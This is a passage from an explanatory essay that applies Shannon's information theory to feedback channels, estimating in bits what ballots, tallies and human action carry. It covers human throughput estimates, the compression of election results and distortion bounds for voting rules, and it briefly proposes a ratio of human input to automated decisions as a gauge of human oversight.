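# Measuring in bits what voting, markets and bureaucracies carry from people to decisions

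## What does it mean to measure a feedback channel in bits?

A feedback channel is any regular route by which what people want or know reaches those who make a decision. Examples include elections, petitions, prices, letters to officials and the reports that field offices send to headquarters. Since 1948 engineers have been able to state in bits how much a telegraph or telephone line can carry, and since the 1960s some political scientists have tried to apply the method to government. Machines now make a large share of the decisions in trading, advertising and the ranking of online content, which gives the method a new use. If we can measure the capacity of the human channels and count the machine decisions, we can divide one by the other, though it is harder to say whether the ratio means anything.

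Feedback channels fall roughly into three kinds. Democratic channels carry citizens' wishes to public officials through ballots, petitions and comments on proposed rules. Market channels carry what buyers and sellers want and know through their trades and the resulting prices. They work without anyone in charge at the receiving end. Bureaucratic channels carry reports up a hierarchy, from the inspector or clerk who saw something to an official with the power to act on it.

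Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, analyses democracy as a communication technology with bandwidth (how much each citizen can communicate) and latency (how long it takes). By Tang's count, a vote in a referendum carries one bit, and a vote in a mayoral race with four plausible candidates carries two. A citizen who chooses among eight candidates once every four years uploads three bits in that time, while the decisions that come back affect daily life quickly. Tang compares this to an internet connection with a very fast download and almost no upload. The bit counts are correct if every option is equally likely to be chosen.

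### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The definition goes back to *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) by the mathematician Claude Shannon, who treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages and ignored its meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Choosing one of M equally likely messages conveys log₂ M bits, which is one bit for two messages, two for four, and three for eight. The logarithm makes quantities of information add up, so two punched cards store twice as much as one.

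Suppose a town council asks residents which of four projects to fund: a library, a road, a park or a pool. If the four are equally popular, each form holds 2 bits, and a clerk could identify any resident's choice with two yes-or-no questions. But suppose 70% of residents want the library and 10% want each of the others. A sensible clerk now asks "is it the library?" first, and is usually finished. Going through the options one at a time, the clerk needs 1.5 questions per form on average, and cleverer bookkeeping over many forms at once can bring that down a little further. The floor is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome given how likely each outcome is:

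H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i. For the town, the formula gives 0.7 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.36 bits. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and highest, at log₂ M, when all options are equally likely. Shannon also proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three modest requirements: the measure must vary smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and give the same total when one choice is broken into two successive ones.

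So Tang's two bits for a mayoral race are a maximum. A citizen's vote carries that much information only if nobody could guess it better than by picking one of the four candidates at random.

### Mutual information and capacity

Entropy describes the messages but not how well they match what the sender meant. To account for errors, Shannon subtracts the uncertainty that remains about what was sent once the signal has arrived. In one of his examples, a line transmits 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and noise flips one digit in a hundred. The remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit, so the line carries 919 bits of information a second. This is less than the 990 digits a second that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Counting correct digits would also give 500 bits a second for a line so noisy that every received digit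 was a coin toss, even though that line carries no information.

What remains after the subtraction is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

X is what the sender meant, Y is what the receiver got, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is zero only if X and Y are independent.

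Suppose one in ten of the town's residents misreads the form and ticks a wrong box, with each of the three wrong boxes equally likely. Before the council opens a resident's form, its uncertainty about what that resident wants is 1.36 bits. After the council reads the form, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the form has provided 0.89 bits of information.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information a sender can achieve by varying how often each input is used. The error-prone form reaches its capacity of 1.37 bits per form when the four projects are equally popular. Shannon's central theorem shows that suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity, but not at rates above it.

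Approaching the capacity given by the theorem requires coding over long blocks of symbols, which usually brings delay. An engineer can spread a message redundantly over thousands of digits, but a resident ticks one box on one form. Capacity is therefore an upper limit for a political feedback channel, and ordinary use will probably carry much less.

### Four quantities that share a unit

People who talk about the "bits" in a vote or a report may mean any of four things, and each gives a different figure for the town's form.

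| Quantity | What it measures | The town's form |
|---|---|---|
| Message size | log₂ of the number of messages the sender could send | 2 bits |
| Message entropy | Average bits needed to record the messages that arrive | 1.51 bits |
| Information about wishes | Mutual information between the sender's wish and the message | 0.89 bits |
| Effect on the decision | How far the message changes what the receiver decides | Close to 0 in a large town |

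The entropy in the table is higher than the 1.36 bits computed earlier because some residents ticked the wrong box. Their mistakes spread the answers more evenly over the four boxes, which makes the forms harder to predict and so raises their entropy. But the mistakes also reduce what the council can learn from the forms, so measuring only the variety of the incoming messages would make the channel look better when it had become worse.

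*Application of information and complexity theories to public opinion polls* (2007) applied Shannon's entropy formula to Greek polls from 2004 to 2007, and described this as something nobody had yet done for opinion about parties and governments. A poll's entropy summarizes in one number how evenly support is spread. It doesn't measure how much a government learned from the poll or did because of it.

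Effect on the decision is the quantity most people care about and the hardest to estimate. Suppose 1,000 residents return forms and the council funds the project with the most ticks. The library is expected to get about 640 and its nearest rival about 120, so the result is almost certain before the count, and removing any single form would not change it. If residents' wishes and mistakes are independent of one another, the council learns nearly 900 bits about the town, but its choice among four projects can carry at most 2 bits. Had the council privately chosen the road beforehand, it would have learned just as much from the forms, but they would not have affected its decision.

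Adding up the bits from several channels also assumes that the channels are independent. The joint entropy of two messages is less than the sum of their separate entropies unless the messages are independent, so a simple total is an upper bound. For example, a thousand copies of the same letter carry far less information than a thousand times what one letter carries.

### Why a summary cannot add information

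Few decision-makers read the original messages. Somebody counts or condenses them first, and a theorem called the data processing inequality limits what can come out. If a wish X shapes a message Y, and somebody prepares a summary Z from Y alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The summary cannot contain more information about the wish than the message did. According to lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, the theorem applies to any rule that turns the message Y into the summary Z, so it covers a tally, an average or a one-page briefing. Xie, in a course on information theory at Duke University, warns that no clever manipulation of the data can improve inference.

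Suppose the town clerk records each form only as "library" or "something else". The information per form then falls from 0.89 bits to 0.55. A consultant who sees only the tally cannot recover the difference by any method, because the tally no longer separates people who wanted a park from those who wanted a pool.

The theorem needs two qualifications. First, some summaries lose nothing. If the forms are anonymous and arrive in random order, the count for each project carries as much information about the town's overall preferences as the whole stack does. Second, the theorem applies only when the summary draws on the message and on nothing else about the sender. A clerk who has talked with residents in the street can add what they said, because those conversations are a second source, and observing more data never reduces the information, according to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare.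 A summary that loses bits can still be useful, since a mayor with ten minutes may learn more from one page than from a thousand forms that go unread.

### Government as a communication system

Describing a state in these terms is nearly as old as the theory. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who coined the word "cybernetics" for the science of control and communication in animals and machines, held in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that a society can be understood only through its messages and the facilities that carry them. Alker, in *The Power of Networks*, identifies this claim as a premise of Karl Deutsch's political theory. Deutsch, a political scientist, taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Wiener worked, and set out his theory most fully in *The Nerves of Government* (1963).

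Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren*, writes that Deutsch took the feedback loop from Wiener and the hope of measuring it from Shannon. In this loop, receptors bring in news from outside, and the government filters it and passes it to a centre of decision. The centre compares the news with selected memories of past events and issues orders, whose results return to the receptors as fresh input. Deutsch's main thesis was that a political system that can no longer learn will not survive for long, and that too much concentrated power can be the cause, since it makes a government less sensitive to its surroundings. He suggested that one could write the history of revolutions as a history of how badly informed the fallen governments were. He also doubted the intelligence of large states, writing in a passage that Alker quotes that Hobbes's Leviathan may be "more slow-witted than his components".

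Deutsch's measurements did not go as far as his theory. *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch* (Merritt, Russett and Dahl, 2001) describes his later research on how decision-making systems handle communications overload, governments' share of the facilities that control the flow of information, and the ratio of a country's internal to its external communications. He assembled counts of transactions such as mail, trade, population movements and language assimilation, but converting them into bits would have required probabilities that nobody had. Alker found an unfinished attempt by Deutsch and Wiener to model how two nations respond to each other, with five pages of matrix equations and far too little data to estimate them.

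Seibel reports that early enthusiasm for political cybernetics gave way to disappointment in the 1970s, largely because people did not agree on where the system was supposed to steer. More recently, *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that loops of any kind are a poor metaphor for decision systems, because information flows in from many places and nobody routinely expects the outcome to flow back to each of them. That is a fair description of voting, since a voter may never find out what difference their ballot made. The objection doesn't undermine estimates of how much information travels one way, but it is a reason not to assume that a channel that carries many bits must be steering something.

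### The control-bandwidth ratio

The control-bandwidth ratio is the human input to a system divided by the number of automated decisions made in it over the same period. If a system takes in a million bits of human input in a year and makes a billion automated decisions, its ratio is 0.001 bits per decision. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) says that every framework for governing AI rests on the premise that the human stays in control, and cites the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. So much law depends on this premise that it would be better to test it. If people lose influence gradually, with no single event to mark the change, a ratio that anyone can recompute each year might show the decline.

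*A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy* (2026) uses a measure related to this ratio. For each decision, it counts how many members of a group were consulted. This requires no probabilities, but it counts a long conversation the same as a nod. The essay *Biological humans collectively exert at most 400 gigabits/s* estimates an upper limit for the ratio's numerator. It multiplies 8 billion people by 50 bits a second, the highest published estimate of how fast a person can process information (most are nearer 10), and treats all their choices as independent. The essay also includes an objection from the AI researcher Nate Soares that a person can press one button to start a machine that keeps acting for them without limit.

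To make the estimates below comparable, all of them cover the United States over one year. Each comes with its assumptions, the quantity it measures (message size, message entropy, information about wishes or effect on the decision), and its order of magnitude, meaning the nearest power of ten. An event that happens every four years counts for a quarter of its bits in each year, which hides the wait between events. For example, the essay's calculation can be scaled to about 340 million Americans. At 50 bits a second, every second of the year, they would produce about 5 × 10¹⁷ bits, and at 10 bits a second about 10¹⁷. Both figures ignore sleep and assume that no two people's choices are related.

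## How fast can one person take in information and act on it?

Every human feedback channel begins with a person noticing something and acting on it, so the speed at which people do this limits how much all the channels together can carry. Human throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person turns what they perceive into chosen actions. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate it at about 10 bits a second, drawing on most of a century of measurements, from laboratory reaction tests to memory contests and video games. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, so a person acts on roughly one bit in every 100 million that arrive.

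The figure of a billion comes from the eye. The voltage of a cone, one of the light-sensitive cells used in daylight, varies over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, and can change about 20 times a second. Shannon's formula for a noisy continuous signal gives about 270 bits a second per cone, or 1.6 billion for the 6 million cones in one eye. This is a capacity, which the cones would reach only if the light on each of them varied quickly and independently. The figure also depends on where one measures. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve, one step further in, carries at most about 100 million bits a second, and *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* cites only 4.3 million for the visual system. The gap between intake and action is enormous on any of these figures, but its exact size means little.

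### From keystrokes to bits

An advanced typist copying a handwritten manuscript types 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At five characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits, and the typist would transmit nearly 48 bits a second.

But English is predictable. Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and the results suggested an entropy of about 1 bit per character once the reader knows what came before. Ten keystrokes a second at 1 bit each make 10 bits a second. Typing mistakes would reduce this figure by the uncertainty they cause, but Zheng and Meister assume a perfect copy. Meister restates the result in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters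 in the next second, which is close to 2¹⁰.

Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, so they evidently rely on the predictability of English to type fast. Each keystroke in ordinary text should therefore count as only a little information.

The figure of 1 bit per character is uncertain. *Information Theory and Language* describes an experiment in which 683 people made more than 100,000 guesses at the next character, which gave about 1.4 bits, or 1.22 counting only trials in which people guessed well. Language models guess better, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used one to get the equivalent of 0.9 to 1.2 bits. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the next character of ordinary web text gets easier to predict as a model sees more of the preceding text, up to about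 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, so the true entropy may be well below 1 bit. A typist probably can't use patterns that long, so the human guesses seem the better guide, and they would put typing at 12 to 14 bits a second.

### What counts as an action

The calculation ignores the typist's blinks and yawns, and how hard the typist strikes each key. Zheng and Meister explain that a rule like this is needed because the entropy of a movement depends on how finely it is measured. An observer who records a scratching finger to the nearest micron will find far more distinct movements, and so far more entropy, than one who records it to the nearest centimetre. Without a task, there is no natural level of precision to choose. When the task is to copy a text, different letters count as different actions, but a one-millisecond difference in how long a keystroke lasts does not matter.

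Throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person's choices determine the outcome of a given task. This definition leaves out activities such as dancing and dreaming, which have no agreed standard of success.

### Reaction times, targets and games

Psychologists began measuring this in the early 1950s. In 1952 William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. Reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. *Interactive Inference* (2025) gives the relation, now called Hick's law, as

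RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely alternatives, a is a fixed delay and b is the extra time for each bit. The following year, Ray Hyman confirmed that reaction time rises linearly with the number of bits, by about 0.2 seconds per bit, or 5 bits a second. Going from three lamps to seven raises log₂(n + 1) from 2 to 3, so it adds about 0.2 seconds.

In 1954 Paul Fitts measured human movement in bits. His subjects moved their forearms rapidly between targets, and he defined the difficulty of each movement as log₂(2D/W) bits, where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of 4 bits. In short bursts, practised subjects achieved 10 to 12 bits a second, so they made such a movement in about 0.33 to 0.4 seconds. Fitts based his measure on an analogy, treating distance as the signal and the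 permitted error as the noise.

The table gives the calculations behind most of Zheng and Meister's other estimates, with these two for comparison.

| Task | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes, 1 bit each | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key for a lamp | Slope of reaction time against bits | About 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
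| Moving between targets | Difficulty divided by movement time | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute, 5 bits each | 13 |
| Playing StarCraft | 1,000 actions a minute, 1 bit each | 16.7 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Playing Tetris | 36 placements, 3 to 4 pieces a second | 15–21 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second, 1 bit each | 28–45 |
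| Recognizing drawings | Two of 1,000 possible objects in half a second | 40 |

Two rows differ from the published summary. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister give about 7 bits a second, but calculating from their own inputs, including 5.2 bits per piece (log₂ 36), gives two to three times as much. They describe the calculation as an upper bound because it treats every placement as equally likely, though a good player would never consider most of them. For the battle game StarCraft, their summary lists 10 bits a second, but the calculation in their appendix gives 16.7 for a champion at the height of a battle.

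The rows for the cube and the deck are evidence against the objection that slow fingers hold back a fast mind. Competitors who solve the cube blindfolded memorize it before they start turning. A record holder took 5.5 seconds to memorize one of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and slightly longer to solve it. If fingers were the bottleneck, memorizing should have taken a much smaller share of the time.

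The agreement between tasks is somewhat less remarkable than Zheng and Meister say. The estimates run from 5 to about 45 bits a second, and those for typing, listening, reading and StarCraft are all based on the assumption of 1 bit per character or action, so they do not independently confirm one another. Many of the performers are also champions or experts working in short bursts. Ten bits a second is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for people doing their best.

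### Why speech comes out at 39 bits a second

One widely quoted figure, about 39 bits a second, is much higher than 10. Christophe Coupé and colleagues analysed recordings of 17 languages in 2019 and found that all of them convey information at about that rate. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research centre, explains the method. The languages carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, and speakers of the denser languages talk more slowly. Reaching 39 bits a second takes nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, or about five at 8 bits each.

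Zheng and Meister's method gives 13 bits a second for English at a comfortable speaking pace, compared with Coupé and colleagues' 39. Most of the difference comes from how much context each method uses to predict what comes next. Someone who hears "thank you very" hardly needs to hear the next syllable, but a method that doesn't use the earlier words counts several bits for it. Zheng and Meister point out that Coupé and colleagues acknowledge the true rate is lower than 39, because their figure includes much of the redundancy of language.

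Other definitions give lower rates. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control* estimates that cognitive control, the high-level process that handles information after the senses encode it, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits a second.

### Objections to the estimate

The sharpest disagreement is over which alternatives to count. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, using 14 major groups of joints with only ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. Real joints can take far more positions. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses a Rubik's cube to explain the gap between such figures and 10 bits a second. A skilled solver chooses which face to turn a few times a second. Each turn also involves the grip, the muscles, touch and the mechanics of the cube,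 but these all support that one choice, so they add nothing to the count. On this view, 10 bits a second describes the slowest and most compressed part of a much busier system.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

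Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way for information to enter the brain. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to edges that covered 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180. Even perfect adaptation to that change amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, over the whole period. This is a good reply to the idea that people unconsciously absorb gigabits from everything they see, but it doesn't answer Sauerbrei, whose examples concern control of the body.

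The body does many things in parallel, but people mostly make deliberate choices one after another. People given two competing tasks delay the second, people at a party follow one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand simultaneous thoughts at 10 bits a second each would shrink the gap between intake and action, and that scientists know almost nothing about why people cannot have them.

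Some experience never becomes action. Angle imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each choice carries one bit, but the player also sees a whole scene, feels the ball and corrects the throw. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) tries to quantify such experience by assuming about 200,000 bits for each distinguishable moment and 15 moments a second, which gives 3 million bits a second.

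Zheng and Meister think much of this richness is an illusion. People feel that they see sharp detail everywhere because they can look anywhere, but they can report very little of what is outside their focus of attention. The main contrary evidence is a 1970 report of one person who seemed to memorize random patterns of 10,000 dots after viewing each for two minutes. That implies a rate of nearly 100 bits a second, but no supporting reports have appeared since.

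The narrow definition is the right one for studying feedback channels, because an election office receives only the mark on the ballot and a shop receives only the order. Neither receives the angle of the person's elbow or their experience of being there, however many bits those contain.

### Would a brain implant raise the limit?

Companies that make brain-computer interfaces have a commercial interest in this question, since a person limited to 10 bits a second has less use for a faster connection. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to build a high-bandwidth link to AI because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would still communicate at about 10 bits a second and could just use a telephone. The implants they cite are slower. One decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another decodes attempted speech at up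 to 62 words a minute, about half the typist's rate.

Angle writes for Paradromics, which builds implants of this kind, and argues that patients want to experience seeing and moving as well as to complete tasks. This argument for high data rates is in the company's interest, but it doesn't depend on disputing the estimate. Angle concedes that if human behaviour runs below 100 bits a second, a modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person wants to do.

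Jiang leaves more room for doubt, because all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist, and its size is an open empirical question. But a decoded thought becomes a person's message only once they have selected and confirmed it, since an implant might pick up a word that its user had considered and rejected. Confirmation takes time, which would slow down any channel meant to carry what people want to say.

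### The ceiling for one person and one year

Ten bits a second over 16 waking hours comes to 576,000 bits a day, or about 210 million a year. The annual total would be about 1 billion bits at the upper estimate of 50 bits a second, and 60 to 85 million at the 3 to 4 bits a second of cognitive control. Counting only waking hours lowers the earlier total for all Americans by a third, to about 7 × 10¹⁶ bits a year.

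These totals limit everything a person does, and politics takes up only a small part of most people's days. People also reach their full rate only under special conditions, such as professional typing or competition. Zheng and Meister note that the world usually changes slowly enough for people to manage at lower rates.

Acting at the full rate also doesn't necessarily reveal anything about a person's wishes. A typist who copies a manuscript for an hour transmits 36,000 bits, but those bits come from the manuscript, and a reader learns almost nothing from them about what the typist wants. Much paid work is like this. Buying something or writing to an official does reveal a wish, but usually through a price or a form that can carry very little information at a time. Tang's 2-bit mayoral vote would use a fifth of a second of a citizen's annual capacity.

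## How many bits does a ballot carry, and how many survive the count?

Tang (2025) counts three bits in a vote for one of eight candidates, which is the most such a ballot can hold. In another conversation, Tang conceded that a vote for president may be "really just one bit". Both figures describe a single contest, while an American ballot usually has many.

### The capacity of different ballots

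A ballot's capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to fill it in. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues count the common kinds of ballot this way in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019). Under plurality voting, which most American elections use, a voter names one of m options, so there are m possible ballots. Under approval voting, a voter ticks as many options as they like, giving m separate yes-or-no answers. A voter who ranks every option has m choices for first place, m − 1 for second and so on, giving m! possible rankings. The same method works when voters score each option from 0 to 5, which allows six possible marks per option.

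| Ballot | Ways to fill it in | Bits, 5 candidates | Bits, 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | m | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Approval | 2ᵐ | 5 | 10 |
| Full ranking | m! | 6.9 | 21.8 |
| Scores from 0 to 5 | 6ᵐ | 12.9 | 25.8 |

Quadratic voting has an even higher capacity. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting v votes for or against an option uses v² credits, so a voter can express strong support but uses up the budget quickly. With 100 credits, a voter has about 2¹⁹ ways to vote on five options and 2³⁵ on ten, so the ballot can carry about 19 bits with five options and 35 with ten.

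Extra capacity helps only if voters use it. A voter who gives a favourite 5 and everyone else 0 on a 26-bit ballot expresses only what a plurality vote would.

### How much a presidential vote reveals

Washington State's 2024 ballot is a good test of Tang's figure because it offered at least eight presidential tickets. State of Washington's *November 5, 2024 General Election Results* (2024) lists Kamala Harris at 57.23%, Donald Trump at 39.01%, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. at 1.4% and five other tickets below 1% each. The entropy of a vote among these eight is about 1.2 bits, equivalent to a choice between 2.3 equally popular candidates. The national figure is about 1.1 bits, with Trump at 49.8%, Harris at 48.3% and everyone else at 1.9%. Tang's concession is therefore more accurate than the original remark.

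Even 1.1 bits assumes that the receiver knows nothing about the voter, and knowing how an American voted in the previous election can reduce it a great deal. For *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025) surveyed a Pew Research Center panel and checked official records to see who had voted. Of the people who voted for Trump in 2020, 85% voted for him again in 2024, 11% did not vote and 4% chose someone else. Of Joe Biden's 2020 voters, 79% voted for Harris, 15% did not vote and 6% chose someone else. Among those who voted both times, about 95% of Trump's supporters and 93% of Biden's stayed with their party. Someone who knew how one of these repeat voters voted in 2020 would learn only about 0.3 bits from their 2024 vote.

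Knowing roughly where a person lives helps much less. Rural voters chose Trump by 69% to 29% and urban voters chose Harris by 65% to 33%, but a ballot from either group still carries about 1 bit. A precinct has to be very lopsided before its ballots become predictable. If 90% of it votes one way, each ballot carries about 0.47 bits.

Abstaining also carries some information. With turnout at 64% in 2024, an eligible adult's choice, counting abstention as an option, had an entropy of about 1.7 bits. Knowing what the person did in 2020 reduces this to about 0.9 bits, roughly two-thirds of which is uncertainty about whether they voted.

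A predictable vote counts as much as any other. The amount of information it carries depends on the receiver, since a campaign with good data can guess the vote better than a newspaper reader can.

### The rest of the ballot

The number of contests on an American ballot varies widely by place. Suppose a typical ballot has 20: a presidential race with eight tickets, twelve races between a Democrat and a Republican, two races with only one candidate, and five yes-or-no measures. Its capacity is 3 + 12 + 0 + 5, or 20 bits, and about 32 if leaving a contest blank counts as a separate answer.

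The entropy is about half of that, because a voter's choices in partisan races are correlated. If 95% of voters stick with the party they chose for president, each further partisan race adds only about 0.29 bits, or 3.4 bits for all twelve. Each ballot measure adds more, because voters have fewer party cues on it. A measure that divides the public 60 to 40 carries 0.97 bits. With 1.1 bits for the presidential race, the total is about 9.4 bits, more than half of it from the five measures.

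Someone who votes in both the presidential and the midterm election therefore sends about 19 bits in four years, if the two ballots are similar. That is more than Tang's three bits, although the presidential vote alone carries fewer than three. At a person's capacity of 10 bits a second, sending 19 bits would take about two seconds.

About 155 million people voted in 2024. Hartig and colleagues give turnout in the latest midterm as 46%, or about 110 million people. Averaged over the four years, general elections carry about 6 × 10⁸ bits a year in message entropy, or 1.3 × 10⁹ in message size. Both round to 10⁹. The estimate leaves out primaries and separate local elections. It also counts the ticks of voters who knew nothing about a contest, which add to the entropy without revealing what those voters want.

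### From ballots to a winner

If n people vote between two options, the tally for one option can be any whole number from 0 to n, so it holds at most log₂(n + 1) bits. For 150 million voters that is about 27 bits, while the ballots could hold 150 million bits. The name of the winner holds at most 1 bit, and less if people already expect the result.

The United States elects its president through the states, which adds stages to the count. Most states give all their electoral votes to one candidate, but Maine and Nebraska can divide theirs, so electoral votes are awarded in 56 blocks. According to the National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results*, Trump won 312 of the 538 electoral votes and Harris won 226. The table follows a two-candidate race through the count, assuming 1,500 voters in every precinct.

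| Stage | Most bits it can hold |
|---|---|
| 150 million separate ballots | 150 million |
| Tallies from 100,000 precincts | About 1 million |
| Tallies from 50 states and Washington, D.C. | About 1,100 |
| Winners of the 56 blocks of electoral votes | 56 |
| Total of electoral votes | 9 |
| Winner | 1 |

The largest drops in the table matter least, because most of the information lost between the ballots and the tallies is who cast which vote, which a secret ballot is meant to hide. The tallies also lose the connections between contests, such as whether the people who voted for a new tax also voted for the mayor who proposed it.

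Most of a national tally's 27 bits are in its final digits, which hardly anyone needs. Stating a candidate's share to the nearest percentage point takes fewer than 7 bits. The more serious loss comes when the tally is reduced to a single bit recording who won, which is the same for a narrow victory and a landslide. Only that bit has legal force, since it decides who takes office.

Published margins restore some of the information that the winner's name leaves out, and precinct results restore much more. State of Maryland's *Unofficial 2024 Presidential General Election Results for President and Vice President* (2024) lists about 1.1 million Election Day votes for Harris and Trump from 1,958 precincts. The statewide tally of these votes carries at most 20 bits. The average precinct had about 560 of them, so its tally carries up to 9 bits, and all the precinct tallies together carry up to 18,000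 bits. The entropy of these tallies is lower because most precincts vote much as they did last time.

Precinct figures show where support is and how firm it is. Some states make them easy to find. For example, the Minnesota Secretary of State's *2024 General Election Results* include maps of the presidential margin in every precinct. Politicians study such figures with the next election in mind, so the extra bits may affect policy even though they don't affect who won.

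### Choosing well with few bits

Voters may not need to send many bits to choose one winner, as long as the bits are useful. Mandal and colleagues study the best result a voting rule can guarantee when each voter sends a fixed number of bits.

In their model, each voter privately assigns a value of zero or more to each of m options, and every voter's values add up to 1, so nobody can gain weight by claiming to care more. An option's welfare is the sum of the values that all voters give it. A voting rule has two parts. It asks every voter a question with k possible answers, which collects log₂ k bits from each, and then it uses the answers to pick a winner. The rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the welfare of the best option and that of the option the rule picks:

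distortion = max (welfare of the best option ÷ welfare of the chosen option)

The maximum is over all the values voters could have. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If the rule picks its winner partly by chance, the average welfare of its choices goes in the denominator.

An example shows how a long ballot can fail. Suppose 900 residents of a town choose among ten projects, and each has 100 points of value to divide among them. Nine of the projects, including a library, are each the favourite of 100 residents. The tenth is a pool, which is everyone's second choice. Two very different towns could produce these rankings:

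- In a single-minded town, all residents give their favourite 100 points. The pool is worth nothing to anybody, and each of the other projects is worth 10,000 points.
- In a flexible town, the library's supporters hardly mind which project wins and give each one 10 points. Everyone else gives 50 points to their favourite and 50 to the pool. The pool is worth 41,000 points and the library 1,000.

A council that sees only rankings cannot tell which town it is in. If it chooses the pool, the pool may be worthless, and if it chooses the library or any other favourite, the pool might have been 41 times better. So no fixed rule for counting rankings can guarantee a distortion below 41 here, although each ranking carries 21.8 bits.

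Now suppose the council asks residents to tick every project worth at least 5 points to them. This takes only 10 bits. In the single-minded town, all residents tick only their favourite, so nine projects tie, and any of them is a best choice. In the flexible town, everybody ticks the pool and it wins. The shorter ballot separates the two towns because it records information about how much people care, which a ranking does not.

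Plurality can also improve with one more bit. Mandal and colleagues propose asking voters to name their favourite and mark their support as strong or weak. With ten options, the line between strong and weak is about 32 points. In the flexible town, the library's votes are now weak, so the rule picks one of the eight projects with strong support. Each is worth 6,000 points, so the ratio falls from 41 to about 7.

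### The general bounds

Mandal and colleagues show how distortion grows with the number of options, m. With fewer than log₂ m bits per voter, the distortion of any rule without randomness has no upper limit. With exactly log₂ m bits, plurality's distortion grows in proportion to m², and no other ballot question with answers of that length does better. Full rankings don't improve on m² either, unless the rule uses a lottery. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) finds that the best lottery based on rankings has distortion of about √m.

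To do better without a lottery, Mandal and colleagues ask each voter for a short list of top choices and an approximate value for each. The rule adds up these values and picks the option with the highest total. Leaving out the other options is fairly safe, because the voter values none of them more than any option on the list. Such a rule can guarantee a distortion of d with about m/d bits per voter. The 2019 paper proved only that m/d² bits were necessary, so a rule using fewer than m/d bits might still have existed.

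*Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, 2020) closed the gap. Apart from logarithmic factors, a fixed question requires m/d bits, and a question picked at random and put to all voters requires m/d³. Halving the distortion therefore roughly doubles the length of the ballot with a fixed question and multiplies it by eight with a random one. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) describes the two papers as giving an almost complete picture of how many bits such rules need.

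Later work has concentrated on which questions to put to voters. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, analyse ballots on which voters sort the options into groups by value, using thresholds that are the same for everyone. With t thresholds and m options, they guarantee a distortion of at most 2(2m)^(1/t). For ten options, this bound is 40 with one threshold, hardly better than the 41 in the town example, but only 5.4 with three. With three thresholds, voters place each option in one of four levels, which takes 2 bits per option, or 20 bits in all.

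| Ballot | Bits, 10 options | Growth of worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 3.3 | m² |
| Favourite, marked strong or weak | 4.3 | At most m√m |
| One threshold | 10 | m |
| Three thresholds | 20 | m^(1/3) |
| Full ranking | 21.8 | m² |

The table covers rules without a lottery. A full ranking takes more bits than three thresholds and guarantees far less.

### How far the worst case should count

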